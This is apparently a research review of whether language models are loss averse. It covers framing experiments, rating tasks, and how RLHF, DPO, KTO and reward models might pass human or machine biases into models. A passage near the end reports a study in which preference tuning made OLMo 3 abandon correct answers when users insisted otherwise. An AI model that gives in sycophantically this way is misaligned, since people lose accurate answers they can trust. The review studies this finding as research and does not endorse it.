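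Ross, Kim and Lo made earlier estimates in 2024, before reasoning models were widely available. They concluded that the models of the time were neither entirely human-like nor entirely economically rational. Two models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B, are among the three weak fits in the newer study. The more recent models mostly follow expected value closely, so estimates from the earlier generation are a poor guide to them.

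### Gains and losses in a story

Tests that use bare coin tosses may miss patterns that appear when a problem has a story. For *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) wrote scenarios about sport, business, careers and international crises, each with one version about gains and one about losses. The models chose between a safe option, a moderate gamble and a large gamble, all with the same expected value. He tested GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 (with and without extended reasoning), and ran each version 25 times per model.

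The safe option scored 0, the moderate gamble 1 and the large gamble 2. The effect is the average score in the loss version minus the average in the gain version, so it can range from −2 to 2. A positive effect means more risk taking over losses than over gains, as prospect theory predicts.

| Scenario | Average effect | Range across the five model versions |
|---|---|---|
| Sports championship | 1.67 | 1.40 to 1.84 |
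| Border dispute | 0.43 | 0.24 to 0.64 |
| Maritime crisis | 0.32 | 0.23 to 0.44 |
| Border dispute, in French | 0.19 | −0.16 to 0.45 |
| Business merger | −0.03 | −0.24 to 0.12 |
| Trade-route dispute | −0.04 | −0.36 to 0.08 |
| Career change | −0.51 | −0.60 to −0.37 |

The largest effect by far came from the sports scenario, which is civilian, so the results do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that military scenarios produced far larger effects than civilian ones. In the career scenario, the effect reversed in every model. Overall, the models took the safe option in that scenario 87% of the time in the loss version and 42% in the gain version.

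The sports result is also weak evidence for prospect theory. In the gain version, the game is tied with two minutes left, and the safe option guarantees a half-point lead. In the loss version, the team is 15 points behind, and the safe option only stops the deficit from growing by another half point. A coach who cares only about winning would take the guaranteed lead in the first case and would have nothing to lose by gambling in the second. Because the two situations differ, a model can choose differently in them without weighting losses more heavily than gains.

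None of the scenarios sets a gain against a loss, so they test something closer to the reflection effect than to loss aversion.

Payne then gave GPT-4o and o3 purely mathematical versions of such problems and reports that the prospect-theory pattern disappeared. He concludes that the pattern is embedded in the language of the scenarios. His conclusion is consistent with the low λ values from plain coin tosses, but a story does not always produce loss aversion. When Marks and Vollberg presented their gambles as decisions about buying shares, GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5 followed expected value almost perfectly in most conditions.

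The difference may come from ties in expected value. All the options in Payne's scenarios had the same expected value, so the models had to rely on something else in the text to choose. In the share-buying task, only about 14% of the choices were ties. A model that calculates first and responds to the wording only when the calculation gives no answer would produce both results. However, Payne found little relation between how often the models calculated expected values and how strongly the wording affected them.

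### Rating one outcome at a time

Marks and Vollberg also asked the nine models how winning or losing a sum would feel, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to 50 (very happy). Each prompt contained one outcome. Eight of the nine models rated gains more strongly than losses, the opposite of what a human-like aversion to losses might produce. Gemini 3 Flash gave gains of £6 to £12 about the maximum rating but rated equal losses only about halfway to the minimum. Llama 3.1 70B, the exception, rated losses more strongly below about £2 and gains more strongly above it. In an earlier study with the same kind of task, people rated gains and losses about equally.

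These ratings favour gains, while the same models' choices show slight loss aversion or none. This doesn't necessarily mean that a model's reported feelings and its choices reflect different values. The tasks themselves could explain the gap, because a model can compare an outcome with an alternative when choosing but not when rating a single outcome.

To test whether comparison matters, the researchers had GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5 rate all the outcomes in one prompt. GPT-5-nano's preference for gains disappeared, and Kimi now rated losses slightly more strongly than gains. The ratings also became almost proportional to the sums, whereas outcomes rated one at a time had received high ratings even for small sums. These new ratings looked much more like the models' choices. The researchers therefore do not treat the original difference between ratings and choices as evidence that models have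 separate values for feeling and choosing.

Some of this change may reflect a simpler way of answering. In 25 of its 30 runs, GPT-5-nano repeated the amounts as whole numbers, such as 12 for winning £12 and −12 for losing it. Those answers balance gains and losses exactly, but perhaps only because the model used the sums as ratings.

The researchers also checked whether models used their ratings when they chose, by putting the models' earlier ratings in the prompt and testing whether those ratings predicted the choices better than the sums of money did. GPT-5-nano's ratings did not. Kimi's ratings predicted its choices better than a single prospect-theory formula for all 30 runs, but worse than formulas fitted to each run separately. The results give no firm evidence that the ratings influenced the choices.

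The rating task is the only part of the study with published results for a base model. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B gave a £5 gain an average rating of about 41 and a £5 loss about −32. Tuning is therefore unlikely to be the only reason that models rate gains more strongly than losses. The evidence is preliminary because the prompts were worded differently from those in the main test, and the study did not include the tuned version of the same model.

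Marks and Vollberg also collected choices from this base model and fitted λ to them while checking how large a sample they needed. They did not report the value, and the formula fitted these choices poorly, as it did those of GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick. The provider withdrew the base model before the main test, but its choices are in the study's public data. Other researchers could estimate λ from them, although the poor fit would make the result hard to interpret. Measuring the effect of tuning would also require choices from the tuned version of Llama 3.1 405B on the same gambles.

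## Whether human preference data could be the cause

In some model families, the tuned version shows a stronger certainty effect or more caution than its base. One plausible explanation is that RLHF trains models on the judgments of people, who are loss averse. At least three other explanations would produce similar differences even if the human judgments were unbiased.

### Four explanations and their predictions

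Annotators, who compare answers for RLHF, may prefer an answer that turns down a favourable bet because they would turn it down themselves. The reward model could then pass this preference on to the chatbot. If this is the cause, the change should appear at preference tuning and depend on human labels.

Alternatively, the pattern may come from the text the base model learned to predict. That text shows many ways of choosing, from those of nervous savers to those taught in statistics textbooks, and a base model can imitate any of them. Tuning could make the model choose like a typical person by default. Supervised fine-tuning could do this without any human comparisons of responses.

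Alternatively, tuning may only teach the model to answer the question. The model's preferences would stay the same, but fewer of its choices would be random, so β would rise and λ would not change. Base Mistral's certainty score rose to about the level of its tuned version after it was given a few unrelated example choices, which fits this explanation well. The result could also fit the previous explanation, since the examples might have prompted the model to imitate a human chooser.

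Finally, developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and give prudent advice, and this caution could carry over to gambles. This may be why the model fine-tuned on harmless, helpful and honest answers invested far less afterwards.

| Source of the change | Stage where it appears | Reward-model scores | Gains and losses | Human or machine labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' loss aversion | Preference tuning | Training on human labels raises the scores of answers that refuse favourable bets | λ rises above 1 | Stronger with human labels |
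| Patterns in human text | Any stage, probably SFT first | Human-like choices score higher even before training on preferences | The whole human pattern, including gambling to avoid losses | Little difference |
| Learning to answer | The first stage that teaches the format | No preference between two well-formed answers | Same λ as the base model, higher β | Little difference |
| Training for caution | Any stage with refusals or prudent advice | The safe option scores higher | The sure option over both gains and losses | Depends on whether the labels reward caution |

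The training stage at which the change appears can't identify the cause on its own, because three of the four explanations allow it to appear during SFT. Mixed gambles, which offer both a possible gain and a possible loss, aren't enough either, since a generally cautious model would refuse them and look loss averse. A choice between a sure loss and a gamble with the same expected loss is more informative, because people usually gamble, while a cautious model would take the sure loss.

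### From an annotator to a model's choices

Suppose a user asks whether to accept a coin toss that wins $150 or loses $100. The toss is worth $25 on average, but someone who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains would refuse it. An annotator has to choose the better of two answers, one that recommends accepting and one that recommends declining.

Loss aversion could influence an annotator's judgment of which answer is better. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists risk aversion among the human biases that could affect annotators' ratings. However, the annotator is judging advice to a stranger and has no money at stake. Even a loss-averse annotator might choose the answer that explains the expected value more clearly.

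The resulting label records only which answer the rater preferred. If the two answers also differ in length, tone or accuracy, the label doesn't show whether the advice about the bet affected the rater's choice.

The reward model then learns to give each answer a score, r, that predicts the labels:

P(annotator prefers declining) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_decline − r_accept))

This is the logistic choice rule again, with scores in place of values. If 70% of annotators prefer the answer that declines, its score should exceed the other answer's by ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85.

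The reward model also has to generalize to bets it has not seen. From a few examples, it might learn that losses count double, that declining bets is good, or that careful-sounding answers are better. Loss-averse annotators could therefore produce a model that is cautious about everything, which would make their influence hard to distinguish from the effect of safety training.

In the last step, reinforcement learning moves the chatbot towards answers with higher scores, while a penalty keeps it close to the model it started from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) give the formula for the ideal result in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. For two answers, it comes to

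odds of declining after training = odds before × e^((r_decline − r_accept) / k)

where k is the strength of the penalty. If the model started at even odds and k = 1, it would end up declining 70% of the time, just as the annotators did. With k = 0.1, the odds would be (7/3)^10, or about 4,800 to 1. RLHF can therefore turn a moderate majority among annotators into a nearly unanimous choice by the model, although real training may stop well before this limit. DPO aims at the same result.

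Most preference data compares answers to ordinary requests, so it would have to involve gambles indirectly. Some requests ask about investing, insurance or leaving a job, and one answer may be bolder than the other. Others are probability exercises, but the better answer to those is usually the correct calculation, so training on them would make a model less like people.

*Olmo 3* lists the sources of the 259,922 prompts in the Instruct version's preference data. About 12% come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and mathematics and safety prompts each make up about 10%. None of the listed sources is devoted to gambles or personal finance.

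### Training on deliberately biased preferences

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested the later steps of this process by simulating annotators who usually prefer biased answers. The researchers used two sets of multiple-choice questions. The first, BRU, has 205 questions on eight biases, including the gambler's fallacy and the sunk-cost fallacy but not loss aversion. The second is the 30-bias benchmark from the cross-tuning experiments, without its questions on stereotyping. It includes loss aversion and framing.

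For each question, they paired an unbiased answer with a biased one. In the main experiment, three-quarters of the labels favoured the biased answer. They fine-tuned base Mistral 7B on these labels to make a reward model, then used the reward model's scores to train Mistral 7B with reinforcement learning. The table shows how often the model gave the unbiased answer on new questions from the larger benchmark.

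| Labels that favoured the biased answer | Ordinary training | Suspect labels given less weight |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 42.4% | – |
| 1 in 2 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 in 4 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 in 6 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Ordinary training amplified the bias, as expected from the formula. The model gave biased answers almost every time when three-quarters of the labels were biased, but its behavior changed little when the labels were evenly split.

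For the last column, the researchers used another language model to estimate how likely each preferred answer was to reflect a bias, and reduced the weight of suspect labels accordingly. The share of unbiased answers rose by more than 80 percentage points on the 21 biases that this model recognized with over 85% accuracy, and by at most 1 point on the four where its accuracy was below 55%. The questions and training settings were otherwise the same, so this is good evidence that the labels caused the collapse.

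On BRU, the model gave unbiased answers about 10% of the time after ordinary training, compared with 49% after training that gave suspect labels less weight. BRU had only 21 questions, so the exact figures are less reliable.

The experiment shows that RLHF can pass on a bias that is common in the labels, but it doesn't show that real annotators' labels contain loss aversion. Horter and colleagues suggest that people's greater sensitivity to losses may affect which answers they prefer, but they simulated the biased labels instead of collecting them. Every training pair concerned a bias, and the test questions came from the same benchmark as the training pairs. A few questions about investing among hundreds of thousands of requests for code and explanations would have a much weaker influence.

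The experiment also falls far short of measuring λ. Its main results combine 29 biases. Because of the flaw in the benchmark's loss-aversion test, a model rewarded for "unbiased" answers to that test could learn to take bad bets.

### What reward-model scores could show

If annotators pass on their loss aversion, it should show up in the reward model's scores before it reaches the chatbot. No published study seems to have tested a reward model on answers to gambles. Research on reward-model bias has mostly covered other biases. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for example, studies five features of style, including length, paragraphs and exclamation marks.

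*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), an earlier paper from Christian's group, comes closest to a framing test. It compares how ten reward models score one-word answers when the prompt asks for the best thing ever and when it asks for the worst. The scores for the worst thing were not simply the reverse of those for the best, an asymmetry the paper likens to human choice. But a framing test would describe the same outcomes in different words, and these prompts ask two different questions.

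A direct test would be easy to run because many reward models are public. Researchers could write one answer that accepts a coin toss and another that declines it, matched for length and tone, then vary the gain G and the loss L. They could estimate λ as *Sparks of Rationality* did for its grid of 100 gambles, using the difference between the two scores in place of the model's choices. A reward model outputs a numerical score, so researchers would not have to handle refusals or sample repeatedly. Problems with only losses would show whether the reward model had learned something about losses in particular or favoured the safe option everywhere.

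A high λ would still not prove that annotators were responsible. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and Christian and colleagues found that the reward model keeps some of the original model's preferences. They studied ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever, the Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "love". The Llama and Gemma base models already differed in the same way.

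They then trained their own reward models from small Llama and Gemma chat models on identical preference data. The difference narrowed during training, but reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons. The experiment measured preferences between words rather than gambles, but it shows that a reward model's bias can come from its base model.

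Researchers could isolate the annotators' influence by training two reward models from the same starting model on the same pairs of answers, one with human labels and one with machine labels. If only the human labels raised λ, that would strongly support the annotator explanation.

### Preference tuning with few human judgments

For OLMo 3, preference tuning mostly did not rely on people comparing answers. *Olmo 3* describes how the Allen Institute used a method called delta learning to build the Think version's preference data from 200,000 prompts. Qwen3 32B wrote every preferred answer, and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote every rejected one. The label depended only on which model wrote the answer, so nobody had to judge either one.

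The Instruct version's data is more varied. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) lists 125,000 delta-learning pairs, 125,000 pairs judged by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 10,000 pairs from longer conversations. For the longer conversations too, a stronger model wrote the preferred answer and a weaker model wrote the rejected one.

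The aim also differed from that of the original RLHF, because the Allen Institute used preference tuning more to improve the model's abilities than to match human values. Further training to imitate Qwen3 32B's reasoning had made the Think model worse, but training on the contrast between strong and weak answers improved it. The Instruct version's score on a set of maths problems rose from 65.1% to 79.6% after DPO.

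*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), the paper behind the method, reports that in similar pairs, the stronger model was sometimes right where the weaker one was wrong on mathematics and coding prompts, and sometimes gave more detail on factual questions. Neither difference is obviously connected to loss aversion.

DPO barely changed OLMo 3's choices between gambles with stated probabilities. But the DPO pairs were machine-made, so we can learn little from this about whether thousands of human comparisons would have made the model loss averse. The reinforcement learning that followed doesn't test the effect of human comparisons either, because its rewards came from automatic checks and a language-model judge.

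Machine-made preference pairs can still change behaviour that none of them directly reward. Blank and colleagues asked models factual questions, then had the user insist that a correct answer was wrong. The 7-billion-parameter Instruct version of OLMo 3 gave in 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. Only 11 examples in the preference data involved a user correcting a fact, and none rewarded the model for abandoning a correct answer.

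The source was probably the models that wrote the answers, since Qwen3 32B gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. When the researchers trained on the delta-learning pairs alone, the trained model gave in 35% of the time, and this fell to 0.6% when they swapped the preferred and rejected answers. Across 15 models trained on answers from different pairs of writer models, the ratio of the two writers' rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates.

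Attitudes to risk might spread in the same way. OLMo 3's choices would then shift in whatever direction the stronger model's choices differ from the weaker one's. *Sparks of Rationality* found a λ of about 1 in two sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning switched on, so training on the Think version's data would be more likely to move it towards expected value than towards loss aversion. This is speculative, because Blank and colleagues did not test gambles.

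Machine-labelled data also varies in its effects. For Tülu 3, a model judge chose between answers from a varied pool of models, and DPO slightly reduced how often the trained model gave in. When Blank and colleagues replaced those answers with ones from the two Qwen models, the rate more than doubled. A comparison of human and machine labels would therefore have to use the same answers for both.

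### Why KTO does not make a model loss averse

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) borrows its training objective from prospect theory, which makes it sound like a way of teaching loss aversion. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, started from the 1992 value function, with its median λ of 2.25, and adapted it to score a model's answers. Its "gains" and "losses" are changes in an answer's probability:

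r = ln(probability of the answer now / probability before training)

The value of an answer then depends on whether its label is "desirable" or "undesirable":

desirable: λ_D × S(c × (r − z))

undesirable: λ_U × S(c × (z − r))

Here S is the logistic function from the choice rule, c controls how quickly the value levels off, and z is a reference point that measures how far the model has moved overall. Training adjusts the model to increase the total value, which makes desirable answers more likely and undesirable ones less likely.

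These formulas don't include sums of money. If training doubles the probability of a desirable answer, r is ln 2, or about 0.69, whether the answer recommends buying insurance or a lottery ticket. What the model learns about gambles depends on which answers are labeled "desirable".

Making the loss function asymmetric, so that it looks more loss averse, could even make the model less loss averse about money. Suppose the labels mark accepting a favourable coin toss as desirable and declining it as undesirable. Raising λ_U, the weight on undesirable examples, from 1 to 2.25 would then train the model more strongly against declining, making it more willing to risk a loss.

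In practice, the asymmetry is usually absent or favors gains. Ethayarajh and colleagues set λ_D and λ_U to 1 by default. When the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples differ, they recommend weights that give the desirable group between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the undesirable group. They found that more sensitivity to gains usually improved results on standard tests, but they suggest that more sensitivity to losses might suit tasks such as preventing toxic language.

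*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* proves that DPO and PPO-Clip, the usual form of PPO, belong to the same mathematical family as KTO, and argues that these methods already build in some human biases. As in KTO, these biases concern changes in the probability of answers, so the proof doesn't imply that DPO or RLHF makes a model loss averse about money.

The experiments by Blank and colleagues also suggest that the data matters more than the training method. When they trained OLMo 3 with KTO or any of five other methods that contrast good and bad answers, the model gave in to users at least as often as it did after DPO. KTO's value function, which is borrowed from prospect theory, did not prevent the model from learning this habit from the answers in the data.

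### Caution over both gains and losses

At least one model shows the pattern that training for caution would produce. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a model called Jev on a framing problem. Jev chose the sure option in all 500 answers to the gain version and in 485 of 500 answers to the loss version, where people usually gamble. On an edited version of the problem, it chose the sure option in all 1,000 answers.

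The probabilities behind these answers were less uniform. In the edited problem, describing the outcomes as losses made Jev about 11 percentage points less likely to choose the risky option, whereas it makes people more likely to choose it. This shift did not show in Jev's answers because Jev strongly preferred the sure option. The study did not compare Jev with a base model, so its caution may not come from tuning.

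*The Long Road to the Same Answer* found little sign that seven other models had inherited human biases about losses. Framing shifted their choices in the opposite direction from people's, and the effect was statistically significant. All seven also leaned away from human loss aversion, but the average was not significantly different from zero, and the test had only five questions, which gave very different results. If annotators or human text had made these models strongly loss-averse, we would expect their scores to lean toward the human pattern. A weaker influence remains possible, because a tuned model can lean away from the human pattern and still be closer to it than its base model was.
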